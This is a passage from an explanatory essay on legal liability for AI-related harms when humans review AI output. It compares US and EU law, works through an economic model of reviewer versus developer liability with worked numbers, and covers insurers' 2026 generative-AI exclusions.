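
The argument is most convincing when the review is nominal, as in the benefits office. It is weaker for a lawyer who could have looked up a citation or a driver who had time to brake. Legislators could make developers liable without excusing these reviewers, since a court can hold both responsible. They would also have to address the deployer, because better design duties would not stop the benefits administrator from giving its caseworkers less than five minutes a file.

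Europe has a particular liability gap for harms to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Botero Arcila wrote about this gap in *AI Liability in Europe* while the EU was considering new product liability rules and an AI liability directive that the European Commission later withdrew. The withdrawn directive would have covered all kinds of harm caused by AI and helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise.

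Without those rules, a job applicant rejected by biased software has to rely mainly on national law. Botero Arcila explains that damage to a fundamental right is harder to prove than a physical injury. The cause is also hard to trace through an opaque system built by many companies, and the human at the end is easier to blame. She cites an expert group convened by the Commission, which found that national laws tend to assume that the person operating a system fully controls it.

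She criticised the withdrawn proposal for its inconsistent treatment of systems that combine people and AI, and wanted it to cover all of them, whatever role the person was supposed to play. When the Commission withdrew it, Europeans lost the help it would have given them with evidence. A developer of biased hiring software may therefore be at less risk from a rejected applicant's lawsuit in Europe than Workday is in the United States.

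### Where a sign-off helps the developer

The table compares how much a reviewer's careless approval or failure to intervene is likely to help a developer whose system contributed to the harm. The European column assumes that the new directive applies to the product.

| Harm | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A patient is injured after a doctor follows the software | Often: a warning to the doctor may be enough, and her fault can reduce the developer's share | No, if the software was defective |
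| A supervised car hits a bystander | Often: the driver's fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages in *Benavides* | No, if the car was defective |
| A driver or user is injured after her own mistake | Yes: her fault can reduce or defeat her claim | Yes: her fault can reduce or defeat her claim |
| A claimant loses benefit payments but is not injured | Often, though negligence law seldom covers such losses anyway | Possibly: the directive does not apply, so national law decides |
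| An approved agent action deletes a business's records | Possibly: the user's carelessness can reduce the developer's share | Possibly: the directive does not apply, so national law decides |
| Biased software rejects a job applicant | Probably not if the review was nominal, on the reasoning in *Mobley* so far | Possibly: the directive does not apply, and the employer is easier to blame |
| An AI answer contains a false accusation | Possibly: the user's own check helped OpenAI in *Walters* | Not in Munich, though German courts differ on AI summaries |

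## Does making reviewers liable weaken the incentive to build safer AI?

When a court assigns more of the fault to a reviewer, the developer pays less for the error and has less reason to prevent the next one. But assigning more of the fault to the developer can weaken another safeguard, because reviewers may stop bothering to check if the developer pays for whatever harm they let through.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. In the model, an expert decides whether to check an AI system's advice before acting on it, and a developer decides how much to spend on making the advice accurate. The case for making the developer liable depends largely on the assumption that buyers cannot observe that spending.

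### An engineer and her AI adviser

Suppose an engineer who owns her firm can use a proven design or a new one for each project. The proven design harms nobody but earns her nothing extra. The new design earns more but may have a hidden flaw that injures other people. An AI system advises her for or against it. She is both the reviewer and the deployer, so the example has only two parties. The model uses these quantities:

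- *H*, the harm that a flawed design causes: $1,000,000
- *V*, the extra benefit of the new design, which she receives whether or not it is flawed: $300,000
- *q*, the chance that the new design is flawed, before she gets any advice: 0.4
- *k*, the cost of checking one recommendation: $10,000
- *m*, the chance that a check detects a hallucination (advice based on false information): 0.5
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), the AI's accuracy, meaning the chance that its advice rests on sound information

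Sound information always leads to the right advice, and a hallucination does so half the time. An AI with an accuracy of 0.5, meaning that half its information is sound, therefore gives the right advice 75% of the time.

The developer starts with a system whose accuracy everyone knows, privately decides how much to improve that accuracy, and sets a price. The engineer then buys the system, receives its advice, decides whether to check it, and chooses a design. In the model, a harmful outcome can also damage the expert's reputation, but the example leaves that out at first.

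Without the AI, the new design would lose an average of $100,000 (300,000 − 0.4 × 1,000,000), so an engineer who had to pay for the harm would always use the proven design. She also uses the proven design whenever the AI advises against the new one. The AI's advice is therefore worth checking only when it favours the new design, because only then can it change her decision.

### If the reviewer pays

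An engineer who pays for the harm weighs the same costs and benefits as society does, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. If accuracy is very low, the new design is too risky even after a check finds nothing wrong. If accuracy is very high, errors are too rare to justify spending $10,000 to look for them. She checks only between these limits:

- lower limit = *A* / [*A* + 2(1 − *q*)(*V* − *k*)], where *A* = (1 − *m*)(*qH* − *V*) + *k*
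- upper limit = *B* / [*B* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*], where *B* = *m*(*qH* − *V*) − *k*

In the example, *qH* − *V* is 100,000, so *A* is 60,000 and *B* is 40,000. The lower limit is 60,000 / 408,000, or about 0.15, and the upper limit is 40,000 / 52,000, or about 0.77.

The developer, however, invests nothing in accuracy. The engineer can't see what the developer spent, so she pays for the accuracy she expects. Once the price is set, spending on accuracy would cost the developer money without earning it more. The engineer understands this, so she expects no improvement and pays only for the accuracy everyone already knows about.

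### If the developer pays

Making the developer liable gives it a direct reason to invest in accuracy. If the engineer follows the AI's advice without checking, harm occurs when the design is flawed and the AI hallucinates a favourable answer, which has probability *q*(1 − *ρ*)/2. Raising accuracy by *x* therefore reduces the developer's expected damages by *qHx*/2, or $200,000 × *x*.

Suppose the improvement costs ½*ax*², where *a* measures how expensive accuracy is. (This simplifies the paper's cost function, in which perfect accuracy is infinitely expensive.) The developer keeps investing until the next small improvement costs as much as it saves, which happens when *x* = 200,000 / *a*. If *a* is 1,000,000, *x* is 0.2, so accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

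The engineer no longer checks, because she would pay $10,000 to prevent a loss that the developer would bear. The table covers 1,000 projects under each rule. About 600 of the new designs are sound and 400 are flawed.

| Starting accuracy 0.5 | Reviewer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sound designs the AI recommends | 450 | 510 |
| Flawed designs the AI recommends | 100 | 60 |
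| Sound designs rejected after a check | 75 | 0 |
| Flawed designs rejected after a check | 50 | 0 |
| New designs built | 425 | 570 |
| Designs that cause harm | 50 (5%) | 60 (6%) |

A check can reject a sound design because the AI sometimes reaches the right answer from false information. The engineer then goes back to the proven design. The next table gives the average result per project.

| Average per project | Reviewer pays | Developer pays |
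|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the new designs built | $127,500 | $171,000 |
| Harm | −$50,000 | −$60,000 |
| Checking | −$5,500 | $0 |
| Investment in accuracy | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Net value | $72,000 | $91,000 |

Developer liability produces more value than reviewer liability, but also slightly more harm. It leads to 145 more new designs per 1,000 projects, 135 sound and 10 flawed. The calculation assumes that $1 million fully compensates for an injury, which is hard to accept if the injury is a death. Reviewer liability would produce more value if the true cost of each injury were above $2.9 million and courts still awarded $1 million.

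### When the AI is already good

Now suppose accuracy starts at 0.8 and improving it costs twice as much, so *a* is 2,000,000. De Chiara and colleagues assume that further gains become harder to achieve as the technology improves.

A liable engineer doesn't check, because 0.8 is above her upper limit of 0.77. The AI recommends 580 of 1,000 new designs, and 40 of those cause harm. The average value is $134,000, which is $174,000 in benefits minus $40,000 in harm.

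A liable developer raises accuracy by 0.1 (200,000 / 2,000,000), to 0.9. The engineer then builds 590 new designs, of which 20 cause harm. The benefits are worth $177,000 per project, the harm costs $20,000 and the investment costs $10,000, leaving a net $147,000. Developer liability now does better on both measures, with harm in 2% of projects instead of 4%.

De Chiara and colleagues prove this more generally. Reviewer liability can produce more value than developer liability only when it leads to worthwhile checking. Above some level of baseline accuracy, developer liability is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

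The result also depends on how risky the decision is. If the chance of a flaw in the example were below 30%, the engineer would use the new design even without advice, and she would not check favourable advice under either rule. Developer liability would then always produce more value, because it is the only one of the two rules that improves the AI. Many routine permission requests from coding agents probably fit this description.

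### Costly accuracy and weak checks

Developer liability is no longer better than reviewer liability if accuracy is expensive enough. Suppose accuracy again starts at 0.5 and *a* is 4,000,000. A liable developer would raise accuracy only to 0.55, and net value would be $71,500, just below the $72,000 under reviewer liability.

The model probably overstates this cost because it has only one developer and one buyer. A real developer can improve its system once and sell the improvement to thousands of customers, while each customer has to pay for its own checks.

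The example also makes favorable assumptions about human review. At an accuracy of 0.5, a check is worth $10,000 only if it catches at least 22% of hallucinations. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. An engineer who caught hallucinations at that rate would sensibly skip the check even if she had to pay for all the harm. Reviewer liability would then lead to neither checking nor better AI, and 10% of projects would cause harm.

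Nominal review resembles this last case, since a reviewer without time or information catches few errors however much she fears a lawsuit. Her employer could help her catch more by giving her more time and better records. The model doesn't distinguish the reviewer from her employer because its expert sets her own working conditions, pays for the checks and keeps the benefit. In the benefits office, the administrator does all three, so the argument for putting liability on the reviewer's side supports putting it on the administrator.

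Checks in the model also never mistake sound information for a hallucination, which is unusual. False alarms, like those the teaching-video experts raised, would make checking less valuable and further weaken the case for reviewer liability.

### Splitting the bill

Courts that apply comparative fault can divide liability between the reviewer and the developer. De Chiara and colleagues expect this to bring part of the benefit of holding either one solely liable. A larger share gives the reviewer more reason to check the AI's actions, or the developer more reason to invest in safer AI.

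But a split can also leave both shares too small. Suppose the engineer pays 67% of the damages and the developer 33%, as in the Tesla verdict. At an accuracy of 0.5, she would check only if she had to pay at least $860,000 per injury, so her $670,000 share isn't enough. The developer has a third of its former incentive and raises accuracy only to about 0.57. About 8.7% of projects then cause harm, compared with 5% if the engineer pays everything and 6% if the developer does.

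This depends on the numbers in the example. If the engineer's share were 90%, she would still check. But a court that sets percentages to reflect past fault may choose a split that gives neither side enough reason to prevent the next injury.

If nobody has to pay for the harm, as could happen in some cases under the RISE Act, the reviewer has no financial reason to check the AI's actions, and the developer has no financial reason to invest in making the AI safer.

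### Making the developer pay only after a check

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the reviewer pays for harm if she did not check the AI's advice, and the developer pays if she did. This gives the reviewer a strong reason to check and the developer a reason to reduce the errors that checks miss.

The engineer would now check at any accuracy below about 0.95. The developer expects her to catch half of the hallucinations, so a given improvement in accuracy saves it half as much in damages. The developer therefore raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7. Only 4% of projects cause harm, the lowest rate so far, and net value is $87,400.

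That result requires the court to know both whether the engineer checked and what she found. If she finds a hallucination but nobody can prove it, she can go ahead anyway, collect her $300,000 and leave the developer to pay for the harm. She then pays $10,000 for a check only to escape liability, and ignores the result. The developer again has to pay for the harm from every error, so it raises accuracy to 0.7. The outcome is the same as under ordinary developer liability, except that money is also spent on useless checks.

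| Rule, from a starting accuracy of 0.5 | Final accuracy | Projects that cause harm | Net value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer pays | 0.50 | 5% | $72,000 |
| Developer pays | 0.70 | 6% | $91,000 |
| Reviewer pays 67%, developer 33% | 0.57 | 8.7% | $78,000 |
| Conditional rule, result of the check can be proved | 0.60 | 4% | $87,400 |
| Conditional rule, result cannot be proved | 0.70 | 6% | $85,300 |

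A log can show when the reviewer opened a file and how long she kept it open, which is some evidence that she checked, but it is harder to get evidence of what she found. A deployer could require reviewers to write down their findings before deciding, though a reviewer who wants to approve the action has a reason to write that she found nothing. De Chiara and colleagues accept that courts may not always be able to apply the rule, and that litigation could cost too much even when they can.

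The rule also gives developers a reason to make checking slow or hard to document, because they pay nothing when the reviewer can't prove she checked. Competition might limit this, since buyers would notice a clumsy interface more easily than a hidden error rate. Once the system's accuracy exceeds about 0.95, the engineer would rather risk paying damages than check, so the developer would escape liability and stop improving the system.

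### Buyers who can measure accuracy

The argument for developer liability is much weaker if buyers can see how accurate the AI is, because the developer can then charge more for a better product. De Chiara and colleagues show that in this case reviewer liability produces the best possible combination of investment and checking.

In the example, if the engineer were liable, the developer would raise accuracy to about 0.70 because she would pay for the improvement, and she would still check. Harm would fall to about 3% of projects, and net value would reach $92,800. If the developer were liable instead and buyers could see accuracy, net value would be $91,500 and harm would occur in 5.4% of projects.

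De Chiara and colleagues think hidden accuracy is the more realistic assumption, because companies often keep training data and system designs secret. Real buyers have partial information. They can learn something about a model in general from published test scores, but a benefits administrator needs to know how often the software misreads medical reports like the ones in its own files. A large hospital could run a trial to find out, while a small clinic probably couldn't. A law requiring developers to publish error rates for specific tasks could create some of the same incentive to build safer AI as developer liability.

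### Contracts and reputation

The two parties could also reach a better result by contract. Under reviewer liability, the developer could promise to cover the engineer's damages, and it would then have a reason to invest. Net value would rise from $72,000 to $91,000, and the two could share the gain of $19,000 per project.

In 2023, Microsoft pledged to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a pledge can attract users and also commit the company to preventing infringement. But AI developers usually write contracts that shift costs to the customer. They may fear that protected customers will stop checking, or may not know how customers will use a general-purpose model. They may also have more bargaining power than their customers.

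A contract that requires the customer to reimburse the developer can also undo developer liability, because it removes the developer's reason to invest in safer AI. The European Union's ban on contracting out of product liability protects the injured person's claim, but it doesn't by itself stop two companies from dividing the cost between them.

In the model, an engineer who pays no damages may still check because a collapsed building would ruin her career. But in the example, she would start checking only if a harmful outcome cost her about $800,000 in reputation, more than two and a half times what she gains from the new design. If reputation matters even more to her, developer liability can lead her to check too much or to avoid the new design when it is worth the risk.

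Developers also have reputations to protect, but the model leaves out repeat customers and bad press. A company that expects to sell its next system to the same hospitals has a reason to improve this one. That incentive depends on customers learning who caused an error. If they blame their own staff, the developer keeps its reputation, as Elish observed of the moral crumple zone.

A better reviewer can also make the developer invest less, because she catches errors the developer would otherwise pay for, but the public may still be safer overall. Suppose that, under the conditional rule, the engineer catches 80% of hallucinations instead of 50%. The developer would raise accuracy only to 0.54 instead of 0.6, but the share of projects that end in harm would still fall from 4% to 1.8%.

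### Reviewers who cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the engineer could pay $1,000,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when people can't afford the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because she can't lose more than she has. She takes too little care, and may take up a dangerous activity that she would avoid if she had to pay for all the harm it caused.

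In the example, at an accuracy of 0.5, the engineer stops checking if she can pay less than $860,000. She then follows favourable advice unchecked, and the share of her projects that cause harm rises from 5% to 10%. If she can pay less than $450,000, she uses the new design even when the AI advises against it, and 40% of her projects cause harm.

These figures assume that the engineer pays for all the harm, however careful she was. In practice, reviewers usually owe damages only if they were negligent. Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because proper care eliminates liability rather than just making it less likely. If courts accepted a check as proper care, the engineer would check as long as she could pay at least about $445,000 in damages. But people injured by errors that her check missed would then have no claim against her and would have to rely on a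 claim against the developer.

People with few assets also have less reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures herself for the full $100,000, 70% of her premium covers losses she would never have paid. She may reasonably buy no insurance.

The remedies Shavell discusses include compulsory insurance, safety regulation, criminal penalties and vicarious liability. Vicarious liability works to the extent that the employer has assets and can control what the employee does. It suits the benefits office well, because the administrator sets the caseworker's time and targets. Regulators could also bar people without enough assets from the activity, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can undesirably exclude some people.

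Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charge careless ones more. Otherwise, a fully insured person has no financial reason to take care. For AI review, an insurer could check approval logs and charge more to a company whose staff approve files too fast to read them. It would be harder to tell whether someone who spent five minutes on a file had read it.

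Developers may also be unable to pay. If the developer in the example could pay only $500,000 for each injury, it would raise accuracy to 0.6 instead of 0.7, and 8% of projects would cause harm. Net value would be $83,000, still more than under reviewer liability. A start-up whose software makes the same error at hundreds of hospitals could owe far more than it is worth. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if either side could not pay, and that governments might then need to regulate AI before it causes harm. They also cite Hay and Spier, who found that making manufacturers pay whatever users can't may help.

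### Insurers exclude generative AI

In 2026, American insurers began to exclude some AI claims. Many companies buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. Older policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI-related losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers have little history of AI losses to base prices on, and that AI can repeat one mistake many times. A badly adjusted inspection system could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed, and each could lead to a claim.

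In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, made three optional exclusions available. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the coverage each one removes.

| Form | Claims excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
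| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The last form matters most to developers and other manufacturers, while the first could affect almost any deployer.

Insurers adopted the forms quickly. By April, five large groups, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use them or similar wording (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 filings of such exclusions with state regulators by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The number of filings doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

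A human sign-off probably won't restore the cover. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer can argue that any contribution by the AI is enough. It could refuse a contractor's later claim because the contractor used AI for a single estimate. The definition of generative AI covers systems that can create "content or responses", and a deployer could dispute whether that includes a program that only scores files or flags fraud.

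Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber insurance or technology errors-and-omissions insurance (which covers professional mistakes), may still cover some AI losses. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute.

Losing insurance could make some companies more careful and others less able to compensate the people they harm. A wealthy developer without insurance pays for its errors itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. A small deployer may go bankrupt and leave the injured person unpaid. When a policy excludes these claims, the company also loses an insurer that might have inspected its review process and charged lower premiums for a good one.

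### Evidence from real products

De Chiara and colleagues support their conclusions with proofs, not data on how developers behave. They cite research by Galasso and Luo on liability and innovation, including a study of medical implants, but how much companies innovate is a different question from whether liability makes their products safer.

Companies improve their products after accidents, but it is hard to tell why. Uber revised its software after the death of Elaine Herzberg, when it faced a federal investigation, bad publicity and a claim from her family. We can't tell from this what Uber would have done if only Vasquez, the safety driver, had faced legal consequences.

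Aviation is the best historical evidence that developers can improve safety without being liable. American courts kept blaming pilots and airlines for crashes involving autopilots, yet automation made flying much safer. Airlines are expert buyers who can compare equipment over many flights, and regulators set standards for autopilot design. Both reduce the problem at the center of the model, which is that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. Most buyers of AI software lack that expertise and have no comparable regulator to rely on.

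Europe may soon provide a better test. Because the new Product Liability Directive covers only newly marketed products, researchers could compare error rates in software released before and after its start date. They would have to separate the directive's effect from the rapid general improvement in AI, perhaps by using products sold only in the United States as a comparison. But many developers sell the same system on both continents, so an improvement made because of European law would also reach American customers.
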